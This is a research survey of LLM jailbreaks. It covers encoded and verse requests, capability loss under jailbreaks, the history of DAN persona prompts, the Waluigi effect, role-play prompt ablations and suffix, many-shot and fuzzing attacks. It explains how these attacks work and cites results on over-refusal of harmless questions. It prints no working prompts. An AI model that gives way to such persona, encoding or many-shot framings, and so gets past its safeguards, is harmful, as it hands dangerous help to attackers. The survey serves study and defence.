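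*Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up on Portuguese verse, notes that the poetry paper by Bisconti and colleagues had not yet been peer reviewed. It interprets the results as support for Wei and colleagues, arguing that safeguards fail to recognise harmful intent in styles unlike instructional prose. This is plausible, but Bisconti and colleagues did not separate the effect of metre from the effects of metaphor, unusual vocabulary or storytelling. If metaphor was the main cause, the models may have missed the harm, which is closer to disguise. If metre was the main cause, the models probably understood the request but had never seen a refusal follow a poem, which would be mismatched generalization in Wei and colleagues' sense.

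### Whether the answers are any use

Not every answer to an encoded request should count as a successful jailbreak, because the attacker may learn nothing from it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, refused to say which tools would cut down a stop sign. When someone sent the question in Base64, the model replied in Base64 with a word of agreement followed by near-nonsense. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which reports the exchange, attributes the nonsense to the model's size.

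In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024) argue that jailbreaks often produce replies with little useful information. Many papers claimed success rates near 100%, but existing scoring methods greatly overstated how effective jailbreaks were compared with human judgements. Souly, Lu and Bowen built a benchmark of questions that call for specific harmful information, with an automatic scorer that measures how much useful information a reply contains. The scorer agreed with human judgements better than earlier ones did. They also found that jailbreaks which get past safety training tend to make the model less capable.

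Measuring that loss is hard, since few researchers can or should check whether instructions for a weapon are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round the problem. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology, and then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. If *A*₀ is the model's accuracy without the refusal training and *A*ⱼ its accuracy under a jailbreak, then

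jailbreak tax = (*A*₀ − *A*ⱼ) / *A*₀

Eight jailbreaks tested on five benchmarks all got past refusals to answer mathematics questions, but accuracy dropped by as much as 92%. The loss was close to zero for jailbreaks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance, and highest for those in which a second model rewords the request, probably because the rewording changes the question.

These two papers weaken the evidence from encoded requests in particular, because a model spends some of its effort on decoding the request and more if it has to reply in code. A 2025 study found that models reason poorly when they write out their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. So a Base64 jailbreak might often get a model to comply and still be a poor way to obtain anything difficult.

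In May 2026, Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* measured how much accuracy five Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers. The test used harmless multiple-choice questions in biology and other sciences. The researchers asked for each answer in ten different ways and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort.

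The ability to decode the cipher explains much of the difference in accuracy. In a sample of transcripts from one difficult benchmark, models that decoded a cipher were much more likely to answer correctly (a correlation of 0.79), and Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. For jailbreaks without ciphers, the loss of accuracy fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up and then stayed small, while for ciphers it fell more gradually. Longer jailbreaks also reduced accuracy more, whether or not they used a cipher.

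The loss in answer quality persisted in some cases. Across all the models, it was nearly twice as large on questions that needed a lot of reasoning as on questions that needed mostly recall (21.8% against 12.0%). In a preliminary trial on a longer task, which the model had to work through in many steps by itself, the loss was 40% for a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. The study covers only one company's models and assumes that results on harmless questions also apply to harmful ones. It measures the quality of answers, not how often each jailbreak works, and the researchers say that most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat the filters Anthropic now runs on its models.

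Of the 19 ciphers, 11 came from outsiders through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding weaknesses. Five came from 2023 academic papers and three from specialist testing organisations. Academics had done the most to publicise ciphers as a weakness, but outside testers later devised many more of them.

### Testing the prediction about scale

In terms of the formula above, Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that larger models would raise *u* and that safety training would not lower *s* fast enough to compensate.

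There is good evidence that *u* rises. GPT-4 read codes that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not. When the prompt included an explanation and examples, it gave readable replies in a shifted alphabet 94% of the time, only months after it had done badly in the Berkeley tests on ROT13, a cipher of the same type. More capable Claude models were also better at decoding. The Anthropic study shows that *q* rises too, which was not part of the 2023 argument. A successful jailbreak of a strong model is more useful to an attacker than one of a weak model.

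The evidence on *s* is mixed. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the smallest model answered none of the 20 hand-written poems, the middle one answered one and the largest answered two. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that a small model may fail to decode the metaphor or may refuse confusing input. But these models differ by only one or two poems, and the Claude models don't fall into the same order. Haiku 4.5 answered two, Opus 4.1 seven and Sonnet 4.5 nine. The company mattered far more than the size of the model. Google's most capable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave unsafe replies to all 20 poems, while GPT-5, a comparable model, gave them to two. OpenAI's safety training kept *s* low for a form of request that its examples may not have covered. Larger models give developers more to protect, but the results for verse suggest that size doesn't determine how well they protect it.

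Simple encodings should be the easiest to defend against, since a developer can automatically generate any number of refusals in Base64. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 refused nearly all requests encoded this way. In the stop-sign exchange, a later and smaller OpenAI model still accepted one, though this is a single case involving a minor offence.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, an April 2026 study by the Japanese firm Aladdin Security, gives success rates of 5% to 15% for Base64 and ROT13 but describes no test that produced them. The firm's own experiment used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and 70 prompts in seven subject areas. One technique alone succeeded 14.3% of the time, and all three combined succeeded 71.4% of the time. These rates equal one-seventh and five-sevenths, and the paper lists them beside counts of one and five successful areas.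 They therefore appear to be shares of the seven subject areas, not of the 70 prompts, which would make the sample seven. None of the three techniques was an encoding. The study is some evidence that defences against single tricks don't protect against combinations of them, but it shows almost nothing about whether models now refuse encoded requests.

A better test would send harmless and harmful questions, encoded the same way, to several generations of one company's models. The harmless questions would measure *u*, as the Berkeley researchers' "unicorn" question did for their thirty methods, and the harmful ones would show whether *s* had fallen as *u* rose. The Anthropic study has already done the harmless part of this test on Claude.

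## Persona prompts from DAN to 2026

A persona prompt states the request in plain words, unlike an encoded request, but tells the model to answer as someone else. Nearly every prompt on Jailbreak Chat used this technique in some form, and forum writers put more effort into explaining it than any other. Their explanations appeared several months before the Berkeley paper.

### DAN and its revisions

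For *Breaking ChatGPT*, published by the news site Insider, Getahun (2023) interviewed the creators of several versions of DAN. One of them, Walkerspider, a college student in electrical engineering, had noticed many users of the forum r/ChatGPT making deliberately "evil" versions of the chatbot. He wanted a neutral character that would ignore the preset restrictions, which he thought also blocked harmless material. He wrote and tested the prompt in about an hour and a half.

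Sources disagree about who came first. Getahun and the Berkeley researchers credit walkerspider. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, credits another Reddit user, Seabout, with the first instructional guide, on 15 December 2022. In the exchange that Slashdot described, DAN gave the date as 14 December, which would mean the prompt was in use a day before Seabout's post. This is weak evidence, because DAN's instructions allowed it to present unverified information.

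On 16 December a user called AfSchool posted a patched version, DAN 2.0. The creator of DAN 2.5 and others noticed that certain words in the prompt, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character, so a persona prompt could trigger the refusal it was meant to prevent. DAN 3.0, which Getahun attributes to David Blunk, came out on 9 January 2023, around the time that OpenAI tightened its restrictions. On 4 February SessionGloomy published DAN 5.0, which gave the character a stock of tokens, took some away for each answer that was out of character, and threatened it with death if they ran out. SessionGloomy told Getahun that it was a fun task, done partly to see how popular the post would be compared with those of other DAN makers.

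Know Your Meme says each patch was harsher towards ChatGPT than the last. By 6 February users were asking whether OpenAI had trained the model to react to the name "DAN", and whether a new name would get round this. OpenAI did not immediately answer Getahun's request for comment, so the record of what it changed, and when, is mostly users' guesses from the model's behaviour. No published test of the first DAN on the December 2022 model has turned up so far. The character outlasted the prompts, and in March 2024 videos of people flirting with a spoken version of DAN spread on TikTok.

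### A character made of instructions

Wei and colleagues explain DAN as a case of competing objectives. The prompt gives dense instructions on how to play the character and dictates how the character's answers begin, so a refusal would go against both instruction tuning and pretraining. In their view, the character matters mainly as a convenient way to pack many harmless-looking instructions into one message.

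The table gives results for the four prompts from Jailbreak Chat. The researchers also tested one of these, Evil Confidant, with its instructions moved into the system prompt of the two OpenAI models. Each percentage is the share of the 32 curated requests that a model answered, and the last column shows whether Claude could still answer the harmless question ("unicorn") under the same prompt.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | Claude answered the harmless question |
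|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% | No |
| Dev Mode v2 | 78% | 53% | 0% | Yes |
| Dev Mode with Rant | 97% | 50% | 9% | Yes |
| Evil Confidant | 66% | 0% | 0% | No |
| Evil Confidant's instructions as system prompt | 88% | 53% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4 refused all 32 requests when the user asked it to be an evil confidant, but answered 17 of them when the same instructions were in the system prompt. The model could still play the part, but the instructions carried more weight when they came from the developer, as the theory of competing objectives would predict. A refusal in the chat window is therefore weak evidence that the model won't play a character, because anyone building an application on it could write the system prompt.

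### What Claude's training blocked, and its price

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 on harmful role play, and against these four prompts the repair was nearly complete.

Under AIM and Evil Confidant, Claude also failed the harmless question. The Berkeley results record only that it gave no correct answer, but a refusal is by far the most likely reason, since Claude had no trouble reading plain English. It had probably learned to react to the wrapper regardless of the question inside. Under the two Dev Mode prompts, it answered the harmless question and refused all or nearly all of the harmful ones, which is what a developer would want. GPT-4 did the same under Evil Confidant. Selective refusal was therefore possible in 2023, at least for some wrappers. The evidence on harmless questions is thin, however, because it consists of one question asked once under each prompt.

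The repair did not extend to other tricks. Claude answered 47% of the curated requests when the Berkeley researchers placed them among unrelated small tasks, a method that involves no character. Training against character prompts seems to have taught Claude to recognise that kind of prompt.

Several DAN makers told Getahun that some filters should exist but complained that OpenAI had made the model too restrictive. Judging by Claude's response to the harmless question, they had a point, though Claude is another company's model. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that OpenAI was running the chatbot as "a data operation" and that users' jailbreak attempts were helping the company build its guardrails.

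### The Waluigi effect

While Reddit users were revising DAN, other forum writers were asking why such a character was so easy to call up. In February 2023 the pseudonymous writer Janus argued on Twitter that ChatGPT's own restrictions defined DAN. A pretrained model can also "do anything", but DAN is a story about doing so in contempt of the rules, and Janus thought it made sense for people to treat DAN as ChatGPT's shadow. The idea is named after Waluigi, Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's games, and Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect* traces the name to Janus's posts of 20 and 21 February.

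In early March, Nardo (2023) turned the remark into a theory in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. The theory builds on a view of language models that Janus set out in 2022. In this view, a model trained to predict internet text learns to imitate whatever produced that text, including real people and invented characters. Its prediction for the next word is a weighted blend of the predictions for every character who fits the conversation so far, and each new line changes the weights. Wolf and colleagues' formula is a version of this blend with two characters.

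Nardo's claim is that after a developer trains a model to have some desirable trait, it becomes *easier* to get the exact opposite out of it. The essay's example is a chatbot instructed to hate croissants. Nardo gives three reasons, and calls them three ways of putting the same one:

- Rules mostly turn up in texts where somebody breaks them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants is a sign that people there discuss pink elephants.
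- Describing a character takes a lot of information, because each trait is a complicated idea. Once the description exists, its opposite needs only a change of sign on each trait.
- Stories pair heroes with villains who have the reverse of their qualities, so a reader who has met the first can guess at the second.

A chatbot that declares its hatred of croissants could therefore be sincere (a "luigi") or a secret rebel who is pretending (a "waluigi"), and the model's replies blend the two. Nardo conjectures that the blend tends to collapse into the waluigi, because a rebel can stay polite indefinitely, while a single rude reply permanently rules out the sincere character.

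Readers of the essay attacked this step within its own mathematics. Suppose that the sincere character is always polite, the rebel is polite half the time, and the two start with equal weight. Each polite reply doubles the odds in favour of the sincere one, so after *n* polite replies the rebel's weight is

1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

and the chance that a rude reply ever appears is 50%, exactly the rebel's weight at the start. Another commenter defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model takes in only a limited stretch of text. If it can look back over ten replies, the rebel's weight never falls below 1 in 1,025. The chance of rudeness then never falls below about 1 in 2,050 per reply, and sooner or later it will happen. That defence weakens as models improve, because in this toy example every further reply the model can look back on halves the floor.

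Nardo answered that training would already have removed rebels who are rude half the time, leaving those who behave perfectly until a particular phrase sets them off. This preserves the theory but makes it hard to test, because no amount of good behaviour counts against such a character and only the right phrase would reveal him. In another comment Nardo conceded that the transitions the essay described "aren't inevitable", because a model can also get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word endlessly.

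The observational evidence came from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which turned hostile in several published conversations in February 2023. Nardo noted that it never turned friendly again. But the conversations came from a list of Bing's bad behavior, which was less likely to include chats that recovered or never went wrong. One commenter had never seen the change happen and suspected cherry-picking.

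The essay's argument about RLHF drew the harshest criticism. Nardo held that raters would reward a rebellious character that pretended to be sincere, so RLHF could not remove it and might make matters worse. A critic replied that training strengthens a character only if that character actually appears during training and scores better than the alternatives, and asked what would cause this to happen. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply posted on LessWrong in September 2023, narrows the claim by arguing that if a trait is simple and the training text already contains both it and its opposite, training for the trait should not make the opposite easier to bring out.

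Wolf and colleagues estimate the prompt length needed as log(1/*α*)/*β*. Safety training makes the bad source rarer (a smaller *α*), which lengthens the prompt, but in their experiment RLHF also made that source about five times easier to tell apart (a larger *β*), which shortens it. Suppose the bad source starts with a share of one in ten. If training cut that share to one in ten thousand, the logarithm would quadruple, and with *β* five times larger the prompt would be a fifth shorter than before. If training cut the share to one in a million, the prompt would be a fifth longer. Whether a given model has a Waluigi effect therefore has to be measured, and the answer could differ from one trait to the next.

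Nardo thought it a mistake for jailbreakers to imagine tricking a well-behaved character into misbehaving. They should instead talk to the chatbot as people in fiction talk to a rebel, so that it continues the story as one. Nardo wrote such a prompt, tried it the same day, and counted its success as good evidence for the theory. One success without a comparison is poor evidence, and the Berkeley researchers provided much better evidence four months later with their neutral greetings and inverted rules. Still, Nardo's forum essay used an explanation to devise a new jailbreak before the Berkeley paper did so more carefully. LessWrong's summary page, *Waluigi Effect*, goes further and calls most chatbot jailbreaks examples of the effect, which makes the theory about as hard to refute as a loose reading of mismatched generalization.

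### Role play without a villain

The forum's ideas entered the academic literature in May 2023, when *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) cited both Janus and Nardo. Shanahan worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, and McDonell and Reynolds at EleutherAI, an open research group. *Nature* published a version of the paper that November.

In one account, a chatbot plays a part. An opening text, usually hidden from the user, sets the scene and briefly describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such a person plausibly would. The conversation adds to this description and can override it, so a user can lead the model into a part quite different from the one its designers intended. The available parts come from the novels, screenplays, interviews and news reports in the training text, where jilted lovers and rebellious machines are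 common characters.

The comparison with an actor is limited because an actor knows in advance who he is playing. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, while a chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. In the same way, it keeps open a range of characters who fit the conversation, and each line narrows the range.

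In discussing jailbreaks, Shanahan and colleagues agree that abusive replies show that the underlying model can support unpleasant characters. But they deny that these replies reveal the model's real nature, or that there is an entity with an agenda or an authentic voice behind them, since with a chatbot "it is role-play all the way down".

The two accounts share a source but differ about why a model plays a bad character. In Nardo's theory, the developer's rules create a particular opposite, which the model can then always easily become. For Shanahan and colleagues, DAN is one of many parts the model can play, and it plays DAN because the conversation calls for it. Nothing in their account makes conversations drift towards bad behaviour. They also consider only the base model, before any reinforcement learning. Their paper therefore explains why a model can play DAN, but little about why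 training against DAN fails or succeeds, which the Berkeley hypotheses address.

### Evidence that could separate the accounts

All of these accounts predict that some persona prompts will work, so another success doesn't help to choose between them. A better experiment would keep the instructions and the fixed opening the same and change only the character, who might be a rebel against the developer's rules, a villain who has nothing to do with them, or a dull professional. If competing objectives alone explain the jailbreaks, the three should do about equally well. Nardo's theory predicts that the rebel will do best. On Shanahan and colleagues' view, characters who are common in the training text should be easiest to call up, while mismatched generalization predicts that characters missing from the safety examples will work better. The last two predictions differ for a figure like the evil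 genius, who is common in fiction and by now probably in every company's safety data as well.

Nardo's theory also makes two predictions that the others don't. First, in long conversations that nobody steers, the model should switch from good behavior to bad more often than from bad to good. Researchers could test this by counting the switches in a random sample of chats, which the published Bing transcripts are not. Second, training a model to have a trait should make the opposite trait easier to bring out. A developer could test this by measuring how much prompting that takes before and after the training.

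In a comment under the essay, Nardo pointed out a problem that would remain even with good data. The same blend of predictions can be split into characters in many ways, which threatens to make the theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". An experimenter testing for a waluigi therefore has to define what would count as one before seeing the result.

### A role-play prompt in three parts

In August 2026, Chowdhury and colleagues published an experiment that tested the parts of role-play prompts separately and together. They used four wrappers, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a red-team exercise and the analysis of a historical case. Each had a persona with an assignment, a scenario around the request, and closing instructions that set out the task, rules and form of the answer. The researchers ran all eight combinations of these parts, from the plain request to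 the full wrapper, on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B, keeping the wording and order of the remaining parts the same. They took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless twin for each, with the same topic and form, to isolate how the models responded to the harm itself.

In the original runs, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests and, averaged over the four wrappers, between 0% and 10.4% of the wrapped ones. The wrapped prompts also omitted the standard system message for every model except Gemma, which could explain part of the drop in refusals. The experiment with eight combinations kept the system message constant, so it better shows what each part contributed.

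| Part added | To a prompt that already had | Average rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closing instructions | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Scenario | Closing instructions | 38.4 points |
| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | 12.4 points |

The persona added least when the other two parts were already there. The story and the instructions about the answer accounted for most of the effect, and those instructions closely resemble refusal suppression. This favours the Berkeley view of the character as packaging. But the study used personas suited to professional settings, not rebels, so it doesn't test Nardo's theory. It also compared prompts with and without a persona, but didn't compare one persona with another.

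Chowdhury and colleagues then looked inside the models. They took the average internal state for harmful requests and subtracted the average for the harmless twins, once for plain requests and once for wrapped ones. Their score compares the two differences:

score = (wrapped difference · plain difference) / |plain difference|²

A score of 1 means the wrapped prompt preserves the distinction between harmful and harmless at full strength, and 0 means none of it remains in the original direction. The researchers measured the score at the words of the request and at the markers just before the reply. When role play had overturned a refusal, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 before the reply. They call this "safety-relay attenuation", meaning that the signal of harm is present at the request but fades before it can affect the answer.

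When the model refused despite the wrapper, the score before the reply was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. This was still far below 1, so a weak signal can sometimes be enough for a refusal.

To test whether the faded signal matters, the researchers added the missing difference back to the model's state just before the reply. At the best settings, this restored refusal in up to 100% of cases. When they removed the signal from plain requests, the model stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. They derived these edits from the same requests they tested them on, and treat this stage as exploratory. For the later experiments, they set aside requests for testing.

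On the reserved requests, they left the prompt alone and shifted the model's state towards what it would have been without the scenario or without the closing instructions. Harmful answers fell in all four models when the prompt had no persona. When it had one, the same kind of edit had much less consistent effects, and in some models hardly any. Removing the effect of the scenario also raised refusals of the harmless twins by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. As with Claude v1.3 and the unicorn question, a change that blocks the wrapper tends to block harmless requests inside it too.

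In Llama, the researchers narrowed the scenario's effect down to three attention heads, small units that carry information from one part of the text to another, all in a single layer. Replacing these heads' output with what it would have been without the scenario reduced harmful answers by 56.2 points (95% interval 49.6 to 62.6). Replacing the output of random groups of heads didn't have this effect. For the closing instructions, the most influential unit was of a different kind and in an earlier layer, and replacing its output reduced harmful answers by 33.3 points.

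It is less clear what these units respond to. The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguish between acting out a scenario and analysing it. Swapping the heads' outputs between the two kinds of prompt changed the answers, but so did swapping them between two wordings of the instruction to analyse. The researchers conclude that the test doesn't isolate a stable distinction, and that they have shown influence but haven't traced a pathway. The detailed work covers one small model, and the whole study covers two English benchmarks and four wrappers that the researchers wrote themselves. Nobody had independently checked the harmless twins, and two of those for AdvBench were faulty, although leaving them out changed no result by more than 0.81 points.

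### ENI LIME and the reply to Constitutional AI

Hobbyists meanwhile kept writing persona prompts. *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) studies a suite of them called ENI LIME, written mainly for Claude. Its author, who goes by Spiritual Spell and describes himself as an independent red-team researcher, distributes it on GitHub, Reddit and his own website. r/ClaudeAIJailbreak, the Reddit forum where people discuss it, has about 37,000 visitors a week. The prompts cast the model as a character who is in love with the user and afraid of losing him, so that refusing a request would mean betraying the relationship.

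Spiritual Spell says he wrote his prompts this way because DAN and similar prompts did not work on a model that could reason about whether its replies agreed with the aims of its training. Anthropic trains Claude with Constitutional AI, in which an AI system checks the model's replies against written principles. He presents ENI LIME as the culmination of his attempts to counter this method, written for models already trained on known persona tricks, and says the romantic relationship is fundamental to its success.

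These claims come from a man describing his own product, and Ackles and Whitson don't test them. His post announcing the prompts shows Claude Opus 4.6 producing several kinds of forbidden content, but it shows only successes and gives no success rate. The first part of his account does fit the record, since Claude v1.3 was already refusing nearly everything under prompts related to DAN in May 2023. The Berkeley tests can't show whether it refused because of reasoning about principles or because Anthropic had trained it on examples of role play, and a jailbreaker would need a different approach in each case. If the training examples were the cause, an unfamiliar kind of character might be enough to get past the refusals, and an elaborate love story would be one of many ways to create one.

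Ackles and Whitson read the prompts as a form of coercive control, a term from the study of domestic abuse for a pattern of domination that goes beyond individual acts of violence. They take their categories from the sociologist Evan Stark and mark, line by line, where one version of ENI LIME matches them. The matches include an identity imposed from outside, rules delivered together with declarations of love, and threats to withdraw affection. They argue that the exchange has the structure of coercive control whatever the model experiences, and they make no claim that the model suffers or about the intentions of people who write jailbreaks.

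DAN 5.0, with its threats of death, would also fit the scheme, so the comparison identifies a feature that hobbyists' prompts had almost from the start. It also contradicts jailbreakers' usual description of their work as setting a model free. Ackles and Whitson, following Shanahan and colleagues, argue that there is no true self under the restrictions to liberate, and that the prompt only replaces one imposed identity with another.

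Ackles and Whitson argue that such prompts work because RLHF trains a model to win the approval of the person rating it, so anyone who can offer or withhold approval can manipulate it. On this account, the jailbreaks exploit the success of the training, and more training in attentiveness to users would not help. The explanation is close to competing objectives, with approval in place of instruction following. It's a reasonable conjecture, but a close reading of one document can't establish it, as they partly acknowledge when they warn that not all their conclusions will carry over to other jailbreaks. They also overstate their case when they write that efforts to make models resist persona prompts have had minimal success. The prompts they study exist because older ones stopped working, according to the person who wrote them. An experiment like that of Chowdhury and colleagues could settle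 the matter for this suite by removing the relationship from the prompt and leaving everything else unchanged.

One of their suggested remedies is to let a model compare its values with those of other copies of itself that are talking to other people, as friends and family can help someone isolated by an abuser. OpenAI's tests with paid attackers used a simpler version of this, in which a second copy checked replies, but it checked only for broken rules and had no information about any relationship.

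Ackles and Whitson mention in a footnote that Spiritual Spell, one of the most popular writers of persona prompts, based his latest suite on forged policy text rather than a character. The suite targets Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, after nearly four years of persona prompts.

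## Automated attacks built from hand-written prompts

Hobbyists have to write new persona prompts whenever a new model resists the old ones. From mid-2023, researchers wrote programs to automate this. These programs need a target result and starting text, and hobbyists had already published examples of both. Other researchers then used hobbyists' prompts to train models to resist them and detectors to recognize them.

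### A search that aims for an agreeable opening

In the same month as *Jailbroken*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described a program that adds a string of machine-chosen tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of a harmful request. The program swaps tokens again and again and keeps the changes that lower

loss = −log P(agreeable opening | request + suffix)

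A lower loss means the model is more likely to begin its reply by agreeing, after which it tends to answer. The search needs a model's weights, so the researchers ran it on small open models and then tried the finished suffixes on companies' closed models.

Zou and colleagues drew partly on the forums in choosing their target. They write that it had already received "some amount of attention in the (manual) jailbreaking community", though they name no forum post. They also cite the Berkeley paper and a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, who had attacked models that handle images as well as text. Zou's group thought the manual version was only marginally successful and easy for developers to train against. Claude v1.3, which ignored the instruction to open agreeably, fits that description. Zou's group also changed the target so that the opening had to restate the request as well as agree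 to it, because otherwise the program could have got an agreeable reply by changing the subject.

The search method came from research. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) described strings that misled language models on many inputs and carried over from one model to another. But Carlini and colleagues reported in 2023 that automatic searches could not reliably break chat models. Zou and colleagues then tested a new method, which found suffixes that a person would be unlikely to write by hand. It got Vicuna to produce the exact target text 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the closest earlier method.

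### Do the suffixes work on other models?

Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes made on open models worked on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2, and 2.1% of requests to Claude. They suspected that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the models used in the search, was trained on text from ChatGPT. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

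Many readers concluded that anyone with a small open model could produce a key to nearly every chatbot. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models. They made new suffixes using the three groups of source models that had done best in the original work. Because some open models answer many harmful requests anyway, they measured only the gain:

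gain = max(0, success rate with the suffix − success rate without it)

The average gain was close to zero on all six models whose developers had used RLHF or DPO for safety: two versions each of Llama 2, Gemma and Starling. Suffixes made on either the 7-billion-parameter or the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model didn't work reliably on the other. Suffixes made directly on the larger model produced an average gain of only 4 points. Two other automated attacks also transferred inconsistently.

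When Meade and colleagues repeated the original procedure, including its cruder scoring, they got similar results for the models that both teams had tested. They attribute their different conclusion to having tested a wider range of models. They left GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 out of their main analysis because OpenAI might have patched them against such suffixes without announcing it. The 84% figure for 2023 therefore still stands, but it is weak evidence about models in general.

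They also found that suffixes are quicker to find and work more often for models that learned to refuse by imitating example replies, without RLHF or DPO. Seven of the 13 models, including Vicuna, learned this way. These models look safe because they refuse many plain requests. Vicuna's low rate of forbidden answers in the 2023 census of forum prompts was thus a poor guide to how it would behave under attack. OpenChat 3.5 is a partial exception, since it also had no RLHF or DPO, but suffixes from other models mostly failed on it.

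### Many examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking needs no search program. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) credits its discovery to Anil and colleagues (2024). The prompt contains a large number of invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, followed by the real request. Language models pick up patterns from the prompt, an ability called in-context learning, and with enough examples they continue the pattern by answering the real request.

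Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law, and the 2025 researchers found the same on Llama 3.1 8B. If *n* is the number of examples, then roughly

−log P(forbidden answer) = *C* × *n*^(−*α*)

where *C* and *α* depend on the model and the kind of request. Suppose, with invented values, that *C* is 16 and *α* is 0.5. With 16 examples the left side is 4, which is a probability of about 2%. With 256 examples it is 1, or about 37%. A developer who tested only short prompts would see almost no problem. The danger also grows as companies let their models accept longer messages, and researchers can use the fitted curve to estimate how a model would behave with more examples than it can yet take in.

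It is unclear whether hobbyists adopted the method. It suits forums less well than a persona prompt because someone has to write or generate all the examples and the finished prompt is very long.

### Forum prompts as starting points

GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN, two programs from autumn 2023, reword existing jailbreaks and keep the versions that work best. Both teams measured what the original prompts contributed.

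*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) started with 77 templates that people had written and posted online. Unaltered, the best template got ChatGPT to answer 99 of 100 forbidden questions, so automation had little to add. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the best template got 20 answers, and 46 of the questions went unanswered with every template. The researchers gave their program up to 500 tries at each of those 46. Separately, they gave it 50,000 tries to find one template that would work on as many of the 100 questions as possible.

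| Templates the program started from | Resistant questions answered (of 46) | Average tries per question | Best new template, on 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% |
| Those that had worked at least once on Llama 2 | 45 | 106 | 47% |
| The five best | 46 | 22 | 57% |
| Only those that had never worked on Llama 2 | 21 | 359 | 53% |

Good starting prompts saved a great deal of effort, and when the program had few tries, they determined whether it succeeded. With 50,000 tries, starting from templates that had failed completely worked about as well as starting from the best ones, which suggests that most of the final prompts' strength came from the search. But every test started from something a person wrote. Even a failed template has the general form of a jailbreak, so these comparisons can't show how the program would have done without hobbyists' help.

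Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, came closer to testing that. Their program borrowed from hobbyists both its starting prompt, a version of DAN, and its way of scoring each rewording, by how likely it made the model to open its reply agreeably. In one test they replaced DAN with a prompt of similar length, then added the parts of their method one at a time. The table shows how often another model judged that the reply answered the request. They created the prompts on Llama 2, then tried them on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

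| Version | Llama 2 7B chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| DAN as written by hand | 3% | 4% |
| Search starting from the substitute prompt | 28% | 32% |
| Search starting from DAN | 42% | 48% |
| The same, with a language model doing the rewording | 58% | 66% |
| The same, with a more elaborate search | 66% | 73% |

Starting from DAN added 14 points on Llama 2 and 17 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though DAN itself had almost stopped working on both models by then. The search added more than DAN did, but the researchers added the parts in a fixed order, and a different order might change how much each part seemed to contribute. The prompt they substituted for DAN also told the model to act as an assistant that responds to every query, which is the central idea of many forum jailbreaks. So the 14 points measure the value of DAN's particular wording, and probably understate how much hobbyists contributed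 to the program.

The researchers also reported a cruder score, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Forum prompts often ban those phrases, so a reply that obeys the ban could count as a success even if it contains nothing useful. In this experiment the two scores were close.

Prompts descended from DAN also stayed as readable as the original. The AutoDAN team tested a filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. On Llama 2, the filter cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 45% to zero but had no effect on DAN or the prompts derived from it. Yu and colleagues found a similar advantage on commercial models, where the five best hand-written templates beat optimised suffixes. In late 2023, programs that refined hobbyists' prompts outperformed programs that generated gibberish suffixes, at least in tests run by people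 who had built the first kind.

### Tactics from private conversations

Most people who try jailbreaks don't post them. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere searched two public collections of real chatbot conversations for jailbreaks. The users in these collections had not been asked to attack anything. A moderation tool picked out suspect conversations, and the researchers sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the 16,854 that drew harmful replies. They identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of these, then had GPT-4 search the rest for those tactics and new ones. GPT-4 marked 105,438 uses of a tactic, which a clustering program sorted into 5,688 groups.

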